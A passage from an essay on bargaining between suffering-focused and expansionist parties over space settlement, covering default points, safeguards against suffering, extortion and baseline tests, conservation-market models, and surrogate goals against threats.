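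Another approach bases the default on what each side would do if the talks failed. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a method in which each side chooses a fallback strategy, and the default is the result of playing the two strategies against each other. This rewards a side for choosing a fallback that harms the other. Suppose the negative utilitarian has a 1 per cent chance of winning, and the expansionists prepare to settle in a way that would cause 50 per cent more suffering than ordinary settlement if she refuses to sign. Her expected suffering without a deal rises from 0.99 to about 1.49 times that of ordinary settlement. The Nash solution then contains no safeguards, and she gives up her small chance of winning in return for ordinary settlement.

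Diffractor looks for kinder fallbacks, but presents this as a possible way forward on an open problem. Some game theorists include threats deliberately. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies a measure of how much a player's position is worth, developed by Nash, Lloyd Shapley and John Harsanyi, that includes the player's ability to threaten others. The measure is reasonable for predicting what powerful parties will get, but it is a poor guide to what they ought to get, since it would reward the expansionists for planning cruelty they don't want.

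Even if everyone agrees on the default, they may disagree about how to divide the gains. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong complains that multiplying them "makes no intrinsic sense at all". He proposes scoring the default as 0 and complete victory as 1 for each side, then choosing the agreement with the highest total score. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as he describes it, uses the same scale but gives both sides the same score, as high as possible. Applied to the safeguards, the three rules give these cuts in suffering:

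| Rule | 10% chance of winning | 1% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 90% | 23% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 83% | 31% |
| Armstrong's total score | 90% | 0% |

All three give the negative utilitarian much less when her chance of winning is 1 per cent. On Armstrong's scale, the expansionists are then only 0.01 of output away from complete victory, so each hundredth of output counts as a whole point. Even safeguards that use little output then count as too large a loss to the expansionists, and she ends up slightly worse off than if she had fought. Armstrong accepts that some deals will leave one side worse off, but he argues that people who don't know whom they will be bargaining with can expect to gain more from such deals than they lose. One reader objected that if two people with linear values had almost equal resources, his rule would give everything to whoever had slightly more.

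A shared default also doesn't protect anyone from lies about preferences. Armstrong (2013) shows in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a liar who knows everyone's preferences can steer all three rules to any outcome that both sides would accept over the default. The liar claims to prefer the default to every other alternative. If both sides lie this way, they usually end up at the default.

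A smaller lie can also benefit the expansionists. Suppose they claim that basic safeguards cost 8 per cent of output when the true figure is 2 per cent. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing the contest, the lie would let them cut suffering by only about 61 per cent instead of 90. It would save them 0.6 per cent of output and nearly quadruple the remaining suffering, so the negative utilitarian should check the cost of safeguards herself.

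### When there is nothing to gain

If safeguards reduce suffering only in proportion to the output they sacrifice, they are no better than leaving galaxies empty, and the two sides can only divide territory. This would happen if the settlers wanted the suffering for its own sake, or if the computations they valued most could not run without it. A suffering-focused party with no chance of winning and nothing else to offer gets no agreement, however little output the safeguards sacrifice, and must rely on the settlers' kindness.

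Overconfidence can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Tomasik suggests this is one reason animals and people fight when they could divide the prize according to each side's odds of winning. Suppose the expansionists think they have a 99 per cent chance of winning, and the negative utilitarian thinks the odds are even. They will agree to a cut of at most 45 per cent, and she will refuse anything below 50. They could reach an agreement if they shared the same estimate, whichever of the two it was.

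Expansionists with convex values may prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To him, an even chance of turning all available matter into one brain is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half of the matter. But mild convexity doesn't rule out the safeguard bargain. If expansionists value the square of output, a 90 per cent chance of winning everything is worth 0.9 to them. Settling everything with basic safeguards, which leaves 98 per cent of the output, is worth 0.98², or about 0.96.

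Much steeper value curves do rule out a bargain of this kind. If value doubles with each additional galaxy, expansionists with a 90 per cent chance of winning all 20 billion galaxies would give up at most about 0.15 of a galaxy to make victory certain. Basic safeguards would take the equivalent of 400 million. The two sides might still agree to draw lots if the contest itself would cause suffering, but the winner would then do as it pleased.

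A negative utilitarian who thinks badness has a limit, and so would rather gamble than divide the galaxies, may also refuse basic safeguards. Suppose safeguards would cut suffering by 90 per cent, but the remaining tenth would still bring the world to 99 per cent of the limit. If she had a 10 per cent chance of winning the contest and leaving the universe empty, the expected badness would be about 90 per cent of the limit, so she would choose the contest.

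## What can a suffering-focused party offer, and what can it ask for?

The most obvious thing a suffering-focused party can give up is a galaxy, and its value depends on who receives it. On the bounded curve used earlier for the common-sense utopia, people who already have the Milky Way would get about 9 per cent of everything they could hope for from a second galaxy, and about 0.9 per cent from a third. Total utilitarians can always use more galaxies, but the party would have to hand over about 1.8 billion to give them an equal 9 per cent. The party can therefore please easily satisfied expansionists with a galaxy or two, but after that, more territory would give them little reason to make further concessions.

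Some people with linear values may care mainly about ownership. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. A negative utilitarian could give such people every galaxy without losing anything she values, as long as the owners kept the galaxies as trophies or filled them with statues that cannot suffer.

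### Giving up galaxies, or letting others fill them

For a suffering-focused party, the downside of giving up a galaxy is usually the suffering its new owners will create there, so the party should agree on safeguards with them first. It can also choose which resources to give to whom. Tomasik points out that paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon, while people who run happy simulations need stars for energy, so the two would gain by swapping. A negative utilitarian has no projects that need such resources, so it can let each group take what it values most.

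The terms of a trade also depend on where the resources are. *Stratified Utopia*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that ordinary wants need resources near Earth and exotic ones need distant galaxies, so the two are nearly compatible. A comment on the post adds that many rival longtermist values would then have to divide the distant part. A party that wants distant galaxies left empty would be competing with those values, and could more easily trade nearby galaxies with people whose wants are ordinary. The offer fails if the expansionists expect to take the galaxies anyway.

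The party can also keep its claim and let others fill its share with lives free of suffering. A strict negative utilitarian loses nothing by this, because such a galaxy is exactly as good to her as an empty one. Suppose she holds a tenth of the galaxies, and complete safeguards leave 80 per cent of output, as in the earlier bargain. Opening her share on those terms gives the expansionists 8 per cent of the most they could achieve. In return she could ask for basic safeguards in the other nine tenths, which would reduce their output by 1.8 per cent of that maximum.

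Someone who gives happiness some weight would be glad to see these lives exist, but she might also want to settle the share herself, with the kinds of happiness she thinks best. People with the strictest view are therefore the easiest to bargain with on this point. The two sides must still agree on what "free of suffering" means. A tranquilist would object to boredom and to minor discomforts such as tight shoes, and an antifrustrationist would object to unfulfilled wishes, even ones nobody notices.

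The suffering-focused party loses nothing by this concession only if the lives stay free of suffering. If each galaxy has a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rule breaks down and leaves it with a suffering density of 10, opening two billion galaxies adds 20 million units of expected suffering. Empty galaxies are also risky, because someone careless may seize them. If that is more likely than a breakdown of the rule, and settled systems are easier to defend than to take, careful residents are the safer choice even for someone who sees no value in their happiness.

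### Dropping opposition to settlement and to speed

Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a great deal. He hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering.

Speed alone is worth little to a patient expansionist. The affectable universe has a radius of roughly 16 billion light-years, and a year's delay shortens it by one light-year. That shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in five billion, or four galaxies out of 20 billion. For a total utilitarian, giving up 2 per cent of output for basic safeguards would be as great a loss as waiting 100 million years. Speed matters far more to people who want those alive today to benefit, or who fear that a rival will reach the resources first.

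Some people who care about the long-term future would rather slow down. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement and resource extraction to keep options open. One reason is that the solar system could supply a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, so whichever country or company took it first might permanently dominate the others. An offer to stop resisting rapid expansion is worthless to people who share this worry, but the suffering-focused party could work with them on delay. The party would also benefit from delay, because research on safeguards is slow and its movement may grow.

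The party could make a more valuable offer by dropping its opposition to settlement itself. If it had a 1 per cent chance of stopping all settlement, giving up that chance would be worth as much to a total utilitarian as 1 per cent of the galaxies, or 200 million. The offer is worth less if other opponents would carry on campaigning, and it is hard to take back once the probes have left.

Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord for charities that campaign for and against gun control. They spend money cancelling out each other's work, so each could withdraw some of that money and give it to a cause both support. Campaigners for and against space settlement could do the same and fund research on safeguards. Tomasik lists reasons why such deals are rare. Each side may think its own money goes further, and the less effective side won't want to accept anything but a one-for-one exchange, because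 doing so would admit that it is less effective. The charities may also do work that the other side doesn't cancel out.

The party can still argue for its views. Tomasik thinks open-minded people gain from hearing good arguments, so honest debate can benefit both sides. Smears and deceptive images only move power from one faction to another, so these are the methods both sides can most easily agree to drop.

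### Supporting survival

A party that expects settlement to add suffering gives up a lot by supporting civilisation's survival, while one that expects humans to keep out crueller settlers gives up nothing. Even the first party can gain by trading its support. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to settle space. If total utilitarians agree to use basic safeguards everywhere in return for a negative utilitarian's help, they gain as long as that help raises the chance above about 81.6 per cent. At that point, expected suffering falls by nine tenths, from 0.8 to about 0.08 of what certain settlement without safeguards would cause, even though settlement has become more likely.

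People who want a common-sense utopia would accept the same safeguards in exchange for an increase of less than half a percentage point, because losing 2 per cent of the Milky Way's resources hardly affects them. People who care only that humanity survives would give up even more.

How much total utilitarians should value this help is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that impartial altruists who care equally about all times should make it their sole priority to reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this, on the grounds that people can greatly influence the long-term future in other ways. If that is right, an expansionist might gain as much from a partner who improves the future as from one who makes it more likely to happen.

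Support for human survival is worth little in a bargain if the suffering-focused party would have given it anyway. Even DiGiovanni, who doubts that suffering-focused altruists should welcome human survival, argues against trying to cause extinction, so a promise not to try offers expansionists nothing new. Money or work spent on preventing pandemics and wars does offer them something new, if the party would otherwise have spent it elsewhere.

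*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes permanently reserving Earth or the solar system for humans, so that people can think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival. A suffering-focused party could support this without giving up much, since almost all the galaxies would remain open to negotiation. Doing so would reassure the people who care most about survival.

### Research and tolerance of mild suffering

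A suffering-focused party would want to research safeguards even without a deal, and expansionists benefit when the research makes safeguards cheaper. If researchers cut the cost of basic safeguards from 2 per cent of output to 1 per cent, a total utilitarian who had agreed to use them everywhere would save the equivalent of 200 million galaxies. The research is worth much less to settlers who have agreed to nothing. They may also suspect that suffering-focused researchers will understate the cost. Joint funding and letting each side check the other's estimates would help with this.

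The party could also monitor settlements. This is useful to expansionists who distrust one another, since a monitor that wants no output for itself has less reason to favour any of them. If a single group has already won, monitoring is a burden to it.

Suffering-focused parties differ in how much they give up by accepting mild suffering in exchange for a ban on the worst suffering. Someone with a threshold view may give up nothing, because on that view happiness can make up for any suffering below the threshold. For a strict negative utilitarian, mild suffering still adds up. Suppose a galaxy contains 9 units of agony and 1 unit of mild discomfort. A ban on agony would leave 1 unit, but if the settlers replaced the agonising processes with a huge number of mildly unpleasant ones that added 9 units, the total would return to 10. A strict negative utilitarian would therefore need a limit on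 the total amount of suffering as well as on its intensity.

Permission to cause mild suffering is worth most to expansionists who value adventure, hard-won achievement or life much as people live it now. Someone who plans to fill galaxies with hedonium gains nothing from it, because hedonium contains no discomfort. The concession can fail if it is too vague, since there is no obvious place to draw a line in Ord's long series of barely distinguishable pains. But the parties only need a line that inspectors can apply, even if it isn't the true moral threshold, and the suffering-focused party can ask for it to be set well below the pains it considers intolerable.

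### What to ask for

The table lists four requests and what three kinds of expansionist would give up by granting each one. The last column is for people who want to spread wild nature to other planets and keep it wild.

| Request | Total utilitarians | People who want a common-sense utopia | People who want to spread wild nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on extreme suffering | Little, if happiness doesn't depend on it | Very little | A great deal, because animals starve and eat one another |
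| Review of painful processes | Delays, and any useful process the reviewers refuse | The same, but in one galaxy | Little, unless the review covers wildlife |
| Inspection rights | Some expense and secrecy | Some privacy at home | Some disturbance |
| Regions left unsettled | One galaxy for every galaxy left empty | About a tenth of what they could hope for, if everything outside the Milky Way stays empty | One habitat for every habitat left lifeless |

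A ban on extreme suffering is the simplest of these to state. It covers the cases that matter most on threshold views, and probably most of the total suffering on other views. It fails as a compromise if some settlers want cruelty for its own sake, since they would lose what they value.

Review is better suited to painful but useful processes. The compromise in Tomasik's robot-training example requires such a review, letting the company use its painful algorithm only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need.

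Tomasik compares this to disputes over animal testing, and thinks a similar arrangement could govern psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds. The company has to justify each painful use, so campaigners don't have to work out which ones it could do without. The weakness is that "clear need" depends on who judges it. A committee appointed by the company would approve almost any use, while one appointed by the campaigners could reject them all. A question sent across the Milky Way takes up to 100,000 years to arrive, so each settlement would need its own committee, or the parties would have to agree on the standard before anyone left.

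A suffering-focused party can also ask for inspections to check that its other requests are being met. Inspections don't prevent suffering by themselves, but a ban that nobody checks may achieve little. Inspectors need access to what settlers compute as well as what they build, since suffering inside a computer may be invisible from outside.

Asking total utilitarians to leave regions unsettled uses up a lot of a suffering-focused party's bargaining power. In the earlier bargain, basic safeguards prevented 45 times as much suffering as unsettled regions did for the same loss of output. The party should ask for unsettled regions mainly where safeguards won't work or where the other side has little use for them.

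The form of an offer can also matter. Tomasik cites findings that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side gives up a sacred value of its own. An offer of stars in return for permitting some torture may insult a person who regards torture as unthinkable. She might listen if the other side gave up something it held just as dear, such as its hope of spreading wild nature to other star systems.

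### Is flourishing without suffering a hybrid good?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two moral views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of those resources on one view is nearly worthless on the other. A use of resources that satisfies both views this way is a hybrid good, such as their example of a society of blissful and wise beings.

By that definition, a galaxy of flourishing lives without suffering is a hybrid good for total utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians, as long as removing the last of the suffering doesn't remove much of the happiness. Negative utilitarians get the best possible result if there is no suffering elsewhere to relieve, and total utilitarians get nearly all the value they could. It is an unusual hybrid because only the total utilitarians want anything built, and the negative utilitarians just want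 it to contain no suffering. The blissful and wise beings, by contrast, have to be built to suit two groups.

This makes the combination easier to achieve than most hybrids of linear views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to be rare. They also describe people whose views look alike but who have little to trade. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, and no single act can honour both. Either of them could gain more by bargaining with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. A total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian are like Annie and Claudia, while two total utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best are more like Annie and Bob.

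The two sides' values are less compatible when expansionists value something that contains suffering. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting "painful killings for the purpose of life support". Robot animals might satisfy some nature lovers, and removing predators would end the fear and pain of being eaten. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to have predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and that "robot beasties" would please him less. Tomasik adds that the robots would probably suffer to some degree. People who think courage or compassion needs real hardship would pose a similar difficulty. With people who hold such values, the suffering-focused party has to bargain over how much suffering to allow, because no design gives both sides nearly everything they want.

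### Preserving Earth and transforming the rest

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what people should wish for if a genie could rearrange the reachable universe in any way physics allows. Many moral views imply that something better than humans could exist, so a genie told to maximise moral value might replace everyone on Earth. Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and turning the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. The final version appeared in the journal *Futures* in April 2026 (Baum, 2026).

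Neither side gives up much. Even if the preserve included the whole Milky Way, almost everything else would remain for transformation, and humans have so far sent only five probes on paths out of the solar system. Baum and Owe also see the plan as a way to avoid war between people who want to build transformative technology and people who fear being replaced by it. They concede that the plan is suboptimal for someone who thinks moral value should be maximized everywhere, and they don't claim to have refuted that position.

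The two sides in Baum and Owe's proposal are preservation and transformation, and a suffering-focused party belongs to neither. Preserving Earth would preserve the suffering of its wild animals, perhaps for as long as the planet stays habitable. Accepting this would be a real concession for a negative utilitarian, but it concerns only one planet, and she could make it in exchange for a rule against suffering in billions of galaxies. She cares far more about what fills the rest of the universe, which Baum and Owe deliberately leave open.

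They also reject leaving the whole cosmos in its natural state, as some environmental ethicists would like, because turning dead planets into places like Earth seems clearly good to them. A negative utilitarian would think this bad, since nothing suffers on a dead planet. They count it as a catastrophic loss if an AI told to maximise happiness fills the universe with smiley faces, but a negative utilitarian would consider that one of the better outcomes.

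One variant divides the cosmos outside the preserve into slices, not necessarily equal, and lets each faction transform its own slice according to its values. Another keeps further preserves around inhabited or otherwise special places elsewhere. A suffering-focused party could leave its slice empty and ask for more preserves. But dividing the cosmos this way may serve that party badly, because each faction would be free to cause suffering in its own slice. The party would do better to accept a smaller slice, or none, in return for a minimum rule on suffering that applied to every faction.

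### Preventing the worst outcomes as common ground

The party may be able to get some of what it wants without offering anything in return. Ajantaival argues that people with very different ethics can share the goal of preventing suffering far greater than any on Earth so far. Someone can want to prevent a disaster with countless badly off victims because of its consequences, because of a duty to the victims, or out of compassion.

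He compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets are outcomes full of suffering. Reducing the risk of extinction is like buying more tickets. People disagree about whether to buy more, but almost everyone should want to improve the tickets they already have. He also suggests addressing the shared causes of several kinds of disaster, for example by promoting cooperation and keeping cruel people away from power.

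The argument is strongest for the very worst futures. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. Replacing it with an empty universe is worth 1 per cent of the best future to a total utilitarian, so she should be willing to give up as many as 200 million galaxies for that, even with nothing offered in return. The argument is much weaker for ordinary settlement. In a galaxy with a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering, removing the suffering adds only a tenth of a per cent to the galaxy's value for her. If doing so reduces output by 2 per cent, she will refuse unless somebody compensates her.

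The claim that everyone agrees therefore depends mostly on the qualifier "all else equal." So the party should campaign openly for protection against the worst futures, which expansionists have their own reasons to want, and concede galaxies only in exchange for preventing suffering that expansionists would otherwise tolerate.

### What if the party has little to give up?

An expansionist can object that this list overstates what the party can offer. A party with almost no chance of controlling any galaxies gives up almost nothing by renouncing them, and ending its opposition doesn't benefit expansionists if that opposition would have failed anyway.

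Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because few other people want them as much as he does. The rest stay in museums or with owners who refuse to sell for sentimental reasons. A suffering-focused party is in a similar position when settlers lose little by using painless methods. It can't outbid anyone for the universe as a whole, but it may be able to secure the feature it cares about most.

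Small groups can also combine. Tomasik suggests that egoists who each want one immortal copy could bargain collectively to avoid negotiating separately. Negative utilitarians, tranquilists and people with threshold views disagree about boredom and pinpricks, but all of them want a ban on torture and could ask for it together.

A small party may have more leverage in a vote than in a contest for territory. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If most voters wanted only a common-sense utopia, they would lose about a tenth of what they could hope for under a ban on settling other galaxies, while total utilitarians would lose nearly everything. A suffering-focused party with enough votes to decide the result could agree to oppose the ban in return for safeguards. This is an honest trade rather than extortion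 only if the party would otherwise have voted for the ban.

These replies help a party that has a little money, a few votes or some useful skill. Even a party that can offer only research may gain from doing it, because settlers have no reason to refuse a safeguard that requires no sacrifice from them. But the party can't ask for much in return if everyone knows it would have done the research anyway.

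## Does paying for restraint invite extortion?

If people know that a party will give up galaxies in return for less suffering, some of them may plan suffering so that the party will pay them not to cause it. Suppose some settlers want a galaxy for their own purposes and would cause 10 units of suffering there as a by-product. A negative utilitarian who pays them to use safeguards that lower the figure to 1 is paying for restraint. Now suppose the settlers hear about her offer and draw up a plan that would cause 50 units, solely to demand payment for going back to 10. If she pays this ransom, she loses resources and the galaxy is as bad as it would have been if the settlers had never heard of her offer.

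One payment can both buy restraint and pay a ransom. Suppose settlers would cause 10 units of suffering if nobody would pay them to cause less, but plan to cause 50 because someone with suffering-focused values will. If she pays them to cause only 1, she has bought 9 units of restraint and paid a ransom for the other 40.

### The baseline test

Someone paying for restraint needs a baseline to compare the planned harm with, so that she can tell restraint from ransom. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

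By this comparison, Alice is an extortionist, but so are honest settlers, since a negative utilitarian usually thinks the world would be better without them too. The negative utilitarian should instead ask what the settlers would do if she were absent, or if nobody cared about suffering enough to pay. If they would still cause 10 units, the baseline is 10. She can reasonably pay them to cause less than that, but should be suspicious if they ask to be paid for not causing more.

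Nobody can observe what would happen if she were absent, and the settlers have reason to exaggerate how bad it would be. Payments for leaving forests standing have the same problem. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) describes a contract under which Norway pays Guyana $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, at 100 tons per hectare, for keeping deforestation below a baseline that the two countries partly negotiated. Raising the baseline by one hectare therefore earns Guyana another $500, even if it saves no trees.

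The baseline can also change because the settlers themselves change. Will MacAskill warns that some groups could modify or bind themselves to produce things that others regard as bad. A group that had made itself love cruelty would pass the test, because by the time of the negotiation it would be cruel even if nobody offered to pay. To catch such a group, the party paying for restraint would have to set the baseline before the change, and might then wrongly treat people who had become cruel for unrelated reasons as extortionists.

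In some disputes, each side can accuse the other of extortion. Jehiel and colleagues mention a deal in which China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries and the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China. If China wanted the money from the sales, it gave up something of value. If it raised the possibility of sales mainly to end the embargo, that was extortion. Likewise, the United States may have imposed the embargo to have something to trade.

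### What executed threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could cancel much of the good that moral trade makes possible. On many moral views, bads weigh more than goods, so most of the future's value could be lost even if people use only a small share of resources to carry out threats.

Suppose 99 per cent of galaxies each produce one unit of happiness, and people use the other 1 per cent to carry out threats that produce one unit of suffering per galaxy.

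| Exchange rate N | Value, as a share of a future without threats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −901% |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could reach the same results if suffering took far fewer resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views that aggregate goods and bads separately are also vulnerable to threats. If people used a large share of resources to carry out threats, most of the value could be lost even on views that give suffering no extra weight.

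The argument covers what would follow if people carried out threats but doesn't show how often they would. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they haven't studied the problem in depth. Little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Carrying out a threat usually uses up resources the threatener would rather keep, so this should happen mostly when the two sides misjudge each other. But even if nobody carries out a threat, people too scrupulous to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who do.

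Suffering-focused parties are especially vulnerable to extortion because they care about suffering wherever it happens, so a threatener doesn't need to reach anything they own. Suppose misery and happiness take equal resources to produce, and someone threatens to fill an empty galaxy with misery. A total utilitarian would give up at most one happy galaxy to prevent this, while someone with N = 1,000 would give up as many as a thousand. A strict negative utilitarian would give up any number of galaxies, as long as the new owners would cause less suffering in them than the threat would. She would find it hard to threaten anyone in return, since causing suffering would defeat her own purpose.

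Other parties are vulnerable to extortion in proportion to how much they care about things outside their control. An extortionist can threaten a deep ecologist with the destruction of a forest, or an admirer of beauty with ugly buildings. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself is much less vulnerable, because she can guard the copy.

### Charging people who only want a rival to lose

Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller can profit from people who don't want what is for sale. Suppose country A would pay 4 for a warhead. Country B has no use for it, but would lose 10 if A got it. The seller can keep the warhead and charge B just under 10, because she will sell to A if B refuses.

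Without B, the seller would have sold the warhead to A for 4, so B is paying for restraint, and the price could be anywhere between 4 and 10. Suppose instead that A would pay almost nothing, and that without B the seller wouldn't bother to sell. If she can commit to giving A the warhead whenever B refuses to pay, she can still collect almost 10 from B, but that payment is a ransom.

She can do better with two rivals. Suppose each values the warhead at 4 and would lose 10 if the other got it. One of them would pay about 14, which is 4 for the warhead and 10 to keep it from the rival. If she sells to neither and charges each 10, she gets 20. Each country ends up 10 worse off than if the warhead had never existed. They could both refuse to take part, but then either could secretly return and buy the warhead for just under 4.

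Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, maintaining them as part of a working arsenal would have cost more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. In 1994, Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling nuclear weapons, though it hadn't built the arsenal in order to be paid for giving it up.

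The owner of an unwanted galaxy could do the same by threatening to offer it to cruel settlers unless a negative utilitarian paid her. Splitting a suffering-focused movement into small groups might not protect it, because the owner could demand a payment from each group and threaten to let the settlers in if any group refused. In either case, an owner who couldn't commit to carrying out a threat that was not in her interest would have to accept a smaller payment.

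### Why a market for leaving things unused can fail

Paying for restraint can also fail when nobody is bluffing. Harstad studies what he calls conservation goods, such as a tropical forest that its owner could profitably cut and someone else wants to preserve. The buyer is content while the trees stand, so he would rather pay later. If the buyer were certain to pay soon, the owner would leave the forest alone and wait for the money, but then the buyer would have no reason to pay. If the owner were certain to cut, the buyer would hurry to pay, so the owner would wait instead of cutting. In equilibrium, each side therefore acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, and the owner may cut before the buyer pays.

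Suppose cutting the forest is worth 10 to the owner, losing it would be a loss of 100 to the buyer, and the price is 50. Both value a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff today. Harstad's formulas then give:

- probability that the buyer buys in a given year = 10/(50 − 10) × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.8 per cent
- probability that the owner cuts if he doesn't = (0.1 × 50)/(100 − 0.9 × 50), or about 9.1 per cent.

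At these probabilities, waiting is worth 10 to the owner, the same as cutting now. The buyer expects to lose 50 whether he buys now or waits a year. The forest has only about a 24 per cent chance of surviving in the long run, although conservation is worth ten times as much to the buyer as cutting is to the owner. If the forest can be divided, the same probabilities become the shares that the two sides buy and cut each year, so about a quarter of the forest is eventually saved.

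The most worrying result for a suffering-focused party is that the owner gains by making cutting more valuable. If she doubles its value to 20 by building roads or finding customers for timber, and the price stays at 50, the buyer's yearly probability of buying rises to about 7.4 per cent and her expected payoff doubles from 11.1 to 22.2. She gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer. A settler who expected payment for leaving a galaxy empty would similarly have reason to invest in equipment for settling it. Once he had the equipment, he really would settle the galaxy if nobody paid, so the investment would allow him to pass the baseline test.

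Caring more can also make the buyer less likely to save the forest. If the buyer's loss from the forest's destruction rises from 100 to 200, and the two sides split the gains from a sale in the same proportions as before, the price rises to about 94 and the forest's chance of survival falls to 14 per cent.

These results depend on the buyer being free to avoid negotiating. Harstad notes that if the owner could force him to negotiate, they would agree immediately. Renting the forest year by year would also avoid a large initial payment, but the buyer would again be tempted to wait. In Harstad's model, renting is better than buying only when conservation is worth relatively little and the forest would be expensive for the buyer to protect. Guarding a distant galaxy would certainly take a lot of resources, but a negative utilitarian might value keeping it empty too much for renting to be better.

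### Refusing to pay and banning threats

The simplest remedy for extortion is never to pay. Suppose a threatener demands 100 galaxies and would have to use 10 of his own to carry out his threat. If he always carries it out when refused, the chance of payment must be above one in eleven for him to gain on average. A negative utilitarian known for refusing could bring the chance below that.

The policy fails if the threatener doesn't believe her, or if he commits himself before he learns about it. She then has to give up the policy or let him fill 10 galaxies with misery. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also warns that, to deter others, threateners may punish people who adopt such policies, and that they would target what those people care about most. He still thinks a commitment to refuse might be valuable.

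She would also lose a great deal by refusing every payment, because she could get the safeguards in the earlier bargain only by giving something up. She could instead pay only for reductions below the baseline, but then she would have to know where the baseline is.

A law against threats would take the burden off individual victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Parties that expect to profit from threats would want compensation for accepting the law, which would itself look like a ransom. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, using the same uncertain baselines. A partial ban could shift threats to other targets. Baumann observes that outlawing death threats can make it more attractive to threaten something else a person cares about.

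### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal is to let threats happen but make them harmless when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Baumann named it. It works like this:

1. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him.
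2. Alice adopts a surrogate goal. She now cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.
3. Bob learns about this and threatens to make the sphere instead.
4. Alice responds as she would have responded to the death threat, paying in the same circumstances and refusing in the same circumstances.
5. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains a platinum sphere and Alice is alive.

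Alice may still lose money, since the surrogate goal doesn't make her any better at resisting extortion. For a suffering-focused party, though, facing threats to make a platinum sphere instead of a galaxy of misery would prevent the worst of the harm. For this to work, the party would have to be as willing to give up galaxies to stop the sphere as to stop the misery.

The surrogate must not interfere with ordinary life, so Baumann chooses an object that almost never occurs naturally, a platinum sphere. Alice could limit her concern to spheres made as threats, but she would then have to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. The surrogate should also be unrelated to her real goals. If she chose to care about preventing murder, Bob could threaten her life and the surrogate at once. Even with the sphere, he might threaten both to increase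 the pressure. Baumann suggests that Alice regard larger spheres as worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes will use more platinum instead.

The new goal should also leave threats about as attractive as before. If the goal makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish Alice for adopting it, and if it makes threats more profitable, she will face more of them. This balance is hard to maintain because platinum might become cheap after a mining breakthrough or scarce after a boom in demand.

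Alice also won't know exactly what each threat would cost Bob. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem, assuming that only the threatener knows costs such as damage to his reputation. Suppose Alice believes that either threat would cost Bob 5 to carry out, but he knows he could kill her at a cost of 3. He will threaten her life, and the surrogate will have achieved nothing. She could choose a smaller sphere that costs only 2 to make, but this would encourage threats from people who previously found them too costly.

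Surrogate goals are also hard to make credible, because people usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Alice avoids danger every day but never does anything about platinum spheres, and if she did, the surrogate would interfere with her life. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that she may have to waste some resources on the surrogate before anyone believes in it. He thinks credibility would be easier for advanced AI systems if their builders could make the systems' goals visible to everyone. Humans can't easily choose what to care about, although he suggests that anger at flag burning might work a little like a surrogate for concern about the country.

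Once Alice really cares about spheres, she also has reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping the modified goals, but admits that this may not be satisfactory.

Suffering-focused parties have an additional problem because they share a goal. A threat to create misery puts pressure on negative utilitarians, tranquilists and people with threshold views all at once, whereas a threat to create a sphere puts pressure only on those who have adopted that surrogate. If each group chose a different object, a threatener might go back to threatening misery in order to extort them all together. The groups would have to agree on a common surrogate, and each might be tempted to let the others make the concessions.

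### Safe Pareto improvements

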